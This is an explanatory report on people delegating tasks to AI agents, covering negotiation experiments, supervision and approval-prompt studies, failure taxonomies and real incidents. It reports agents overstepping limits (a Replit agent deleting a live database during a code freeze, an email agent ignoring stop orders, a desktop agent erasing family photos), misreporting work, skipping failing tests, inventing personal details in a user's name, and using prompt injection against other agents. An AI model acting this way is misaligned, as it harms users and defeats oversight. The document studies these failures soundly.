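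| Outcome | Effect of the stronger model | Effect of aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received by sellers | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95, allowing for asking price (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid by buyers | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The price effects are sizeable given that the median item cost $12, and they could be much larger for a single item. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

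People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker model, Haiku. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. They were 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results.

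The ranking is weaker evidence than the fairness scores. With 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with either a real preference for Opus or no preference. Participants were also ranking bundles of different items, so someone who liked a book that Haiku had found might reasonably have overlooked a few lost dollars. Still, they saw the results of all four runs before answering, whereas a customer with a weaker agent would normally see only the one price it obtained.

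Anthropic found no evidence that telling agents to bargain aggressively helped buyers, but it could not rule out that this helped as much as a better model did. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for aggressive buyers that runs from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. That interval includes the $2.45 saving that came with the stronger model. The figures in the table therefore support a weaker conclusion than Anthropic's, which was that the model mattered much more than how people told their agents to bargain.

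Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) later tested this more thoroughly. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. With that many repetitions, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one small sample. But Anthropic chose which instructions to vary, and they may differ from each other much less than what 299 strangers would write.

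### Why the two experiments need not conflict

Anthropic itself notes that Project Deal is "somewhat in tension" with the findings of Imas, Lee and Misra. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this, but that is an interpretation, since no one has varied these features one at a time.

Most importantly, Claude interviewed each of Project Deal's participants about items, prices and limits, so they did not have to write their instructions from scratch. These questions would have prevented many of the omissions that separate a good playbook from a bad one. If the interview drew out much of what people would otherwise have had to think to specify, it would have reduced the differences between them before the bargaining started.

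The participants all worked for an AI company and had volunteered to let an agent trade for them, so their skill at delegating probably varied much less than the general public's. If skill varied little among them, it could not explain much of the variation in their results.

Project Deal also tested only one aspect of wording, the style of bargaining, whereas the 73% in the car experiment covers everything an author wrote. Some of the content of the instructions in Project Deal may well have mattered. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Anthropic rightly removed the effect of asking prices to isolate the effect of style, but a person's asking price is part of their instructions. The aggressive sellers may have owned better things, though, so the $6 does not prove that asking for more leads to a higher sale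 price.

Project Swap offers some support for this distinction between style and content. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. An instruction to bargain harder would not have supplied missing information, such as an owner's dislike of crime novels.

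The findings about models also look contradictory, because better models made little difference in the car experiment. One possible reason is that both sides were upgraded, so neither gained an advantage. In Project Deal, an Opus agent often faced a weaker opponent. Opus sold items to Haiku for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus was on both sides, although the items in the two groups were not exactly the same.

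### Other tests of wording

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied specific lines of the prompt themselves instead of having other people write prompts. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. Each prompt stated the agent's patience as a number for how much value a deal lost with each round of delay. In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets the larger share. The stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. The rest came from the model's capability, which side made the first offer, and whether the buyer's private information pointed to high or low demand.

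The 90% isn't comparable with the 73% in the car experiment, because Liang and Xu chose how far to vary patience, and a factor that researchers vary widely will account for a large share of the result. They also point out, more usefully, that the patience written into a prompt need not match the user's real patience. A firm that urgently needs parts can tell its agent to bargain as if it had all month. An ordinary person might truthfully mention needing the money by Friday and end up with a worse price. There is no simple rule to teach people, because the best setting varied with the role and the model.

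Liang and Xu also qualify the lesson of Project Deal that a stronger model gets better terms. It held among OpenAI's models, where a buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when it switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini. But it didn't hold across companies, as Alibaba's highly capable flagship kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships.

Style had a clearer link to results in a competition where people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with each other. Liang and Xu report that it involved 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents, whose messages were positive and grateful and asked questions, were more likely to reach deals and gained more value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but they tended to have long conversations, which often ended without agreement. MIT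 Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* summarises the finding as a consistent advantage for warm agents over ruthless ones.

These are correlations, so people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. But they suggest one reason why Project Deal found no effect. If a hard bargainer gets better terms in some deals and loses others altogether, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out, and a study of 69 people could easily miss an effect that is detectable across 180,000 negotiations.

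There is much less evidence from outside bargaining. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that highly fluent users kept refining the output until they got what they needed, while less fluent users accepted what they were given. The paper plausibly predicts that less fluent users will succeed less often, but it infers this from their behaviour. The finding also implies that writing the first instruction is only part of the skill. Someone who starts with a vague request can still correct the answer, as long as they see it before anything irreversible happens. Participants in both of Anthropic's markets and in the final tournament of the car experiment did not have that opportunity.

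In software, researchers have studied vague requests mainly as a problem for the agent to solve. For example, AmbigSWE by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, cited in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), deals with agents that interact with users to clarify underspecified coding tasks. Such work can show how an agent handles a vague request, but not which people make vague requests or what they lose as a result.

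### A good price is not the same as a safe result

The car experiment and Project Deal measured money, and neither measured safety. Advice that helps people get better prices can differ from advice that keeps them safe. The advice given to participants in the car experiment used strict price limits as an example of bad prompting, which makes sense for instructions that have to work at many different prices. For someone whose agent can charge a credit card, a strict limit is one of the most useful things to write. The participants who scored highest on surplus may not be the ones who would set the best limits, but no one has tested this.

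Some ways of winning more money are harmful. In the negotiation competition, prompt injection was highly effective against other agents. A score based on value counts this as a success for the person whose agent did it, even though the person on the other side has in effect been cheated. Outsiders can also lose. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* describes a simulated market in which agents running on Google's Gemini set production for two competing firms, and argues from it that the language of a prompt can encourage tacit collusion. Such collusion would benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

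A well-worded limit does not guarantee a safe result. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that bargain for shoppers and merchants, found that buyers' agents could disregard a budget their user had set and complete purchases the user could not afford. Discussing the research in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Jiaxin Pei said he would "not at all" trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. When an agent ignores a clear budget, the fault lies with the agent, and better wording may not help much.

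Liang and Xu came closest to measuring safety, by counting how often agents accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties. The weakest models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships never. All the models received the same style of prompt, which spelled out the payoffs, so the difference came from the models. The experiment cannot show whether a careless prompt would have led the stronger models to accept such contracts too.

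Project Deal produced two small mistakes that its price data did not capture. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, an agent invented personal details, including a recent move to a new home, and presented them as its user's own. Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. Neither mistake did much harm among colleagues, but an agent that makes false statements in a person's name could do far more harm in a rental application or an insurance claim. The agent that bought the snowboard evidently had no information about what its user already owned. A sentence about his equipment might have prevented the purchase, but a change of tone would not have.

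## Can users tell when an agent is going wrong?

An agent can get a task wrong even when the user words it carefully, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the user notices. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices than people with the stronger model but rated their deals just as fair. Most of the evidence on how well users supervise agents and check their work comes from programming, where people adopted agents early and researchers can establish whether the result is correct.

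### Letting the agent run, and stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned the prompts off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

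Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore interprets the extra interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, reporting the same data, emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

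The Decoder's caution seems right, because the rate is per turn and some turns contain far more actions than others. In Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If those numbers applied here, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. The calculation is rough because expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the tool, but it shows that experienced users could interrupt more often per turn and still supervise each action less.

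Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their likely cause. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction, which covers both errors they had spotted and facts they had forgotten to mention. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Comparing how well the two groups supervise would also require knowing how many errors each group let pass.

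The experienced group was also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many of these users were probably professional programmers, who may have supervised agents differently from the start.

Even a skilled supervisor can be too slow to stop an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, includes cases where agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably have reacted. Watching closely does not help in such cases unless the agent must wait for approval.

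### Approving by habit

When agents do wait for approval, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. By June 2026, 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts they see, either by bypassing permissions altogether or by clicking "don't ask again" for commands in the shell, the text interface through which an agent can run almost anything on a computer.

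Users who approve 97% of requests are not necessarily careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do object to some things. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so rejecting one is weak evidence that they would recognise a dangerous command.

Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

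The decline looks like habituation, in which each harmless prompt makes the next one seem less worth reading. This can happen without users deciding to pay less attention, so they may not notice it. Attention usually recovers somewhat after a break. Some of the decline could have another cause, because testers who click quickly would also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Habituation during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some probably brought the habit from other software, some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because the code was not theirs. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. An independent test on people's own files might well find a higher refusal rate,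 but the rate would have to be several times higher for prompts to look like a reliable safeguard.

Phone users behaved similarly long before there were agents. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed users all the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and they could either accept the whole list or cancel. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, such as whether an app that can read a calendar can also edit it.

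Felt and colleagues treat responding to a warning as a series of steps. The person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. Their study measured people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether attention had worn off or had never been there. It does show that attention and understanding fail separately. Reading every prompt does little to protect someone who cannot tell what a command does.

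In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. A prompt asking permission to delete that job would have looked reasonable, and the user would have had to read the name and know it was the wrong one to refuse.

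Some people do act on warnings. In the laboratory study, 20% of participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by mentioning bad permissions in app reviews. That works less well for agents, because thousands of people install the same app, but hardly anyone besides the user will see an agent's request to delete a particular file.

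### The failures that users report

Approval prompts cover only the actions for which an agent asks permission. To find out what else goes wrong, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 that described a delegation failure, sorted these into types, and then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. The result is a taxonomy called MANDATE, with 23 types of failure in seven groups:

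| Group | Types | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | It reports work that it never did |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | 15.7% | It takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it has reason to be |
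| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | It gives customers' names to someone who should not have them |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, it marks them to be skipped |

Some of these failures are obvious and others are nearly invisible. A user can see that an agent has been running for an hour without producing anything. Misrepresentation is harder to spot. One Reddit user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. The Muse error message about a payment that had actually gone through is another example.

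The shares do not show how common each failure is. An automated classifier found failures in 4,367 of the posts, about 2.7%. About 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. More importantly, people can only post about failures they have noticed. If agents often leave files unchanged and users rarely find out, Reddit will contain few complaints about it.

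The mix of complaints also changed over the 18 months. Adherence failures, such as ignoring an instruction, fell from 31% of reported failures to 21%, while problems with termination and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks. If so, users now have longer runs to supervise and more work to check at the end.

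### Rated noticeability and its limits

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who often delegated tasks to agents. Each participant considered five of the 23 failure types, each with a short scenario, and said whether they had experienced it. They also rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again. This produced 365 sets of ratings, or 14 to 17 for each type.

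The types of failure that participants considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity score, 4.24, and was among the types rated hard to notice. Asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.93, and users can hardly miss it because they receive the request.

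This is a correlation between opinions. Nobody measured how often people notice an agent bypassing a security control, or how much damage this does. Participants may have rated some failures as more serious because they could go undetected. That would be reasonable, but it would produce a negative correlation even if hidden failures caused no more damage than visible ones.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but considered it plausible. They may have learned the signs from experience. But people can only report failures they noticed. Someone whose agent had secretly bypassed a security control would truthfully answer that this had never happened to them. The experienced group therefore leaves out people who failed to notice, which would raise its ratings even if nobody had learned anything from experience.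 The other data are consistent with this problem. Types of failure that participants rated easier to notice tended to be those that more of them had experienced (a rank correlation of 0.46), and only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information said it had happened to them.

Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who only found it plausible, and were more willing to go on delegating. One explanation is that they knew how to recover. One participant whose agent had exceeded its scope listed every change it had made, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand. After that, this person routinely reviewed the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. Such a failure is minor for someone who keeps old versions and knows how to restore them, but it could destroy weeks of work for someone who keeps none.

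Habituation would explain the ratings equally well. Mittal and colleagues point out that two participants who had thrown away an agent's work, including the one who redid the fix, rated the failures near the bottom of the scale. People who have come to expect lost work may no longer consider it serious. The survey also has a selection effect, because anyone who stopped using agents after a very damaging failure would not have qualified.

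The remedies participants described are slight evidence for competence over habituation. Those who had experienced a failure more often proposed clearer instructions or more manual checking, while those imagining one more often proposed restricting what the agent could do. But participants were describing what they would do, and a person can intend to check everything and still approve the next 50 prompts without reading them. To separate competence from habituation, researchers would have to plant failures and see who catches them.

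The survey provides no direct evidence about novices, because all participants were frequent users. Nearly all (97%) had at least a four-year degree, and 77% worked in software engineering or research. Novices might notice fewer failures than these participants, but they might also be more suspicious of everything an agent does.

Even these experts struggled to recall failures without prompting. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific delegation failure, and none mentioned excessive flattery. Yet 13 of the 16 who later read about excessive flattery recognised it from their own experience. A survey that only asks people whether an agent has ever gone wrong will therefore miss many failures.

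### Who catches a planted defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted failures in a coding agent's work. They had 36 people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, complete six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the check fail. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

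Participants readily identified the visible errors but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Results differed by how people had rated their own Python:

| Self-rated Python | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.041), but its direction is more trustworthy than the size of the gap because the groups at either end are tiny. The beginners' 16.7% is two defects out of twelve, so one more success would have raised it to 25%.

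By contrast, people who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at fixing defects than people who rarely did. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that people learn to catch errors simply by using agents a lot.

Few people failed because they did no checking. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

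One task shows why generic checking fails. Participants had the agent write a function to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test involving a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and know that the balance should be zero. This requires understanding refunds at least as much as understanding AI.

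Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects, but it does give an idea of how long checking takes. Someone who uses an agent to save ten minutes may have little reason to spend five of them looking for a defect that probably isn't there.

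After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks revealed more and they interpreted the results better. Part of the improvement may be specific to the experiment, since one participant said this feedback suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Outside a laboratory, users often never learn which errors they missed.

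A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people did the tasks with a correct one in between. But it fits how habituation works, and suggests that a single success may be enough to restore a user's trust.

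### Knowing the task and knowing AI

Knowing the task also mattered in a much larger dataset, Anthropic's study of expertise across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and spots the case it handles wrongly, would count as an expert.

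Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people with intermediate or greater knowledge. The relative gap was wider once something had gone wrong. Novices recovered to a verified success in 4% of these troubled sessions and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of them without writing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, so they do not simply reflect experts choosing easier tasks.

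Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. This is consistent with the experiment on silent defects, because Python was part of the task in that experiment.

However, the ratings are partly circular. When Claude rated users' expertise, it considered what they asked it to verify and who corrected whom. Users who caught errors would therefore tend to get higher ratings, and catching errors also makes a session more likely to succeed. The findings are good evidence that people who check well get better results, but less convincing evidence that knowledge is what makes them check well. The small experiment is better evidence on that question.

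Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task seem to help with different parts of checking. Users who understand AI know not to rely on the agent's own report, and that asking the same agent to check its work is not a second opinion. Knowledge of the task helps them recognize specific problems, such as a "refundable" hotel rate that pays back only in credit. No experiment has yet varied the two kinds of knowledge separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

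Agents also let people produce things they cannot check. Lovable's agent builds apps from users' descriptions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that the agent wrote the function controlling access to data backwards, so it blocked people it should have let in and let in people it should have blocked. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A programmer might have thought to test access control by logging in as a stranger and trying to read someone else's data, but a person who has never built an app may not know that it needs testing.

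Even people who know the subject catch only some of what goes wrong. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12% of the errors made by one set of agents in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught many errors themselves, so the remaining errors were not all missed. The agents tended to find problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. For instance, the human spotted calculations of a sample's orientation that were not based on valid peaks in the data. A user who does not know what a sensible result looks like cannot check for such errors.

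### Confidence is a poor guide

Users could make up for weak checking by getting help when they are unsure, but only if they tend to be unsure when the agent's work is wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. It barely changed in the second round, even though they had just seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Less experienced programmers, who most needed help, were not correspondingly less confident.

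Knowing more about AI may make people worse at judging how well they perform with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the published version of the research covers two experiments with some 500 people, who could earn extra money by judging their performance correctly. They are therefore unlikely to have overstated their scores just to boast.

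On tests like this one, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Overconfidence may therefore be as common among people who know AI well as among the less skilled, although skilled users may have other ways of avoiding harm, such as keeping backups. The participants were answering exam questions with a chatbot, so the finding may not carry over to supervising an agent that spends money.

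One reason for misplaced confidence is that AI systems explain themselves fluently. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on self-assessment with AI, describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People may mistake reading a clear explanation for understanding the problem. An agent's closing summary of its work could easily have the same effect, though that is an inference.

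The same paper notes that people using AI can also be underconfident, or switch between overconfidence and underconfidence depending on the task. An underconfident user who distrusts everything will do work twice or give up on agents that would have helped. The paper also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that people with a more accurate sense of their own ability relied on AI more sensibly and got better results with it.

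People's sense of how carefully they had checked was a better sign of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings did not allow comparisons between people, because people used the scale differently. But an individual user is probably better off asking "did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "am I sure it's right?"

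## Do less skilled users suffer more accidents with agents?

How much harm weak checking causes also depends on how much work a person gives the agent. Someone who rarely checks anything but uses an agent once a month may have fewer accidents in a year than a careful programmer who uses one all day. Skilled users probably have more exposure, meaning they give agents more chances to do damage and with more at stake, but less vulnerability, meaning each chance is less likely to end in harm. They could therefore have more accidents per year but fewer per task.

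### Why incident counts mislead

The number of failures that get past a person over some period is a product of three things:

undetected failures = number of tasks × share of tasks that fail × share of failures the user misses

A missed failure is one that the user does not catch when checking the result. It may still come to light later, for instance on a bank statement. With invented numbers, a year for two imaginary users might look like this:

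| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 400 |
| Share that fail | 10% | 5% |
| Failures | 2 | 20 |
| Share of failures missed | 60% | 20% |
| Missed failures | 1.2 | 4 |
| Missed failures per 100 tasks | 6 | 1 |
| Noticed failures | 0.8 | 16 |
| Noticed failures per 100 tasks | 4 | 4 |

The expert misses more than three times as many failures in total as the novice, but the novice misses six times as many per task. An insurer estimating next year's claims would want the totals, while a company deciding whether its agent is safe for beginners would want the rate per task.

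Public records give neither figure, because people can report only the failures they notice. If both users reported everything they noticed, the expert would file 20 reports for every one from the novice. Per task, they would look equally safe, because both notice four failures per 100 tasks, even though the novice's agent fails twice as often. The exact tie is a coincidence of these numbers, but in general, the worse people are at noticing failures, the safer they look in the reports.

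Real reports seem to be at least this unreliable. Mittal and colleagues ranked types of failure by how many participants recognised them from scenarios. This ranking had almost no correlation with the rankings from unaided recall (a rank correlation of −0.06) or Reddit posts (0.03). The comparison covers types of failure, not types of user, but there is little reason to expect the same reports to rank users any better.

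The invented rates in the table may also be too high or too low. The table uses a ratio of three to one, but in the experiment with planted defects, beginners in Python missed silent defects about twice as often as advanced programmers did. Both groups in the experiment were tiny.

The failure rate is harder to guess, because skilled users tend to give agents longer tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer interviewed in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, such a system completes all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 23% of novices' prompts in Claude Code (about five actions each) and 46% of experts' (about twelve) would lead to an error. Skilled users could therefore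 have a higher failure rate per task simply because they attempt longer tasks, so a fair comparison has to match tasks by length and difficulty.

Exposure can also change faster than skill. If the novice in the table went from 20 tasks to 100 at the same rates, their missed failures would rise from 1.2 to 6, more than the expert's total. Practice might improve the novice's checking, though the planted-defect experiment gave no sign of that.

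So far the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. Estimating the money lost also requires multiplying by the average loss and by the share the user never recovers. Suppose the novice's missed failures cost $50 each and the expert's $200, because the expert trusts the agent with more valuable work. Suppose also that the novice recovers 20% of the money and the expert 70%. The novice then loses $48 a year, or $2.40 per task, and the expert loses $240 a year, or 60 cents per task. Losing $48 may still hurt someone on a low income more than losing $240 hurts a well-paid engineer.

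The formula also leaves out failures that people notice too late to prevent the damage. Those make up most of the well-documented accidents.

### Four accidents and what skill would have changed

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, tried out a coding agent from Replit in what NDTV described as a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, an order to leave the code alone. It then told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

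The agent ignored an explicit instruction, so clearer wording would not have prevented the deletion. Technical skill could have, because a programmer used to running live services would normally have given the agent a separate copy of the database to work on. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had since begun separating development databases from live ones automatically and had improved its rollback system. He also promised Lemkin a refund.

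Skill, or perhaps stubbornness, mattered more in the recovery. A user who believed the agent would have given up on data that was still there. Knowing the product would have helped only up to a point, because a description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack covers "any database changes" but refers to the development environment. Even someone who had read it might have doubted that it applied to a live database.

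The second accident happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs and far from a novice. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox and told it to suggest what it would archive or delete but, as TechBriefly (2026) quotes her, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. She used her phone to order it to stop several times, but the agent replied that it would "keep looping until we clear everything old", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. She had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

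Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction. When a long session fills the space a model has for text, the agent compresses earlier material so that it can continue, which is called context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that her main inbox may have been too large. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files.

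Yue did what most guides would recommend. She stated a clear limit and first tried the agent on an unimportant inbox, where it worked for weeks. But that inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, so the trial was weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one, and by her own account it made her overconfident. If the agent had had permission to read emails but not to delete them, the limit would have held even if the model lost the instruction. The useful skill is knowing that an instruction in a conversation is weaker than a setting that blocks the action. Yue probably knew that already, which suggests that some accidents come from lapses in caution that more knowledge would not prevent.

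Records of these two accidents differ on how bad they were. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. In Yue's case, Goldman reports that an entire inbox was deleted, while the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Any total of losses based on such records would depend on which ones were used.

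In the third case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent reported the failure itself, so nobody had to detect it. A screenshot described by Futurism shows that it wrote, "I made a mistake while reorganizing the photos."

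The photos were hard to recover. According to dev.ua, the agent had deleted them through the terminal, which bypasses the trash, and iCloud had already synced the deletion. Standard recovery tools also failed. Apple's support staff then helped Davidov restore the photos with a less obvious iCloud feature, which people have 30 days to use, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. Someone who gave up after checking the trash and iCloud would have lost the photos permanently once that period ended.

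A separate copy of the photos would have made the accident trivial, and making one takes little technical knowledge. Cowork also lets users choose which folder it can open, but this protects only files outside that folder. He had delegated the task, but the photos were his wife's. In a shared household or office, the person who loses something may have had no say in how the agent was set up, so a study that records only the user's own skill and losses would miss part of the harm.

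The evidence is thinner for ordinary purchases. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints about Instinct, an assistant that people text and can connect to their credit card. One user wrote on X that he asked it to look up a flight's cancellation terms and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 over a restaurant reservation he never authorised. Both stories rest on the users' own posts, and nobody knows how skilled either user was.

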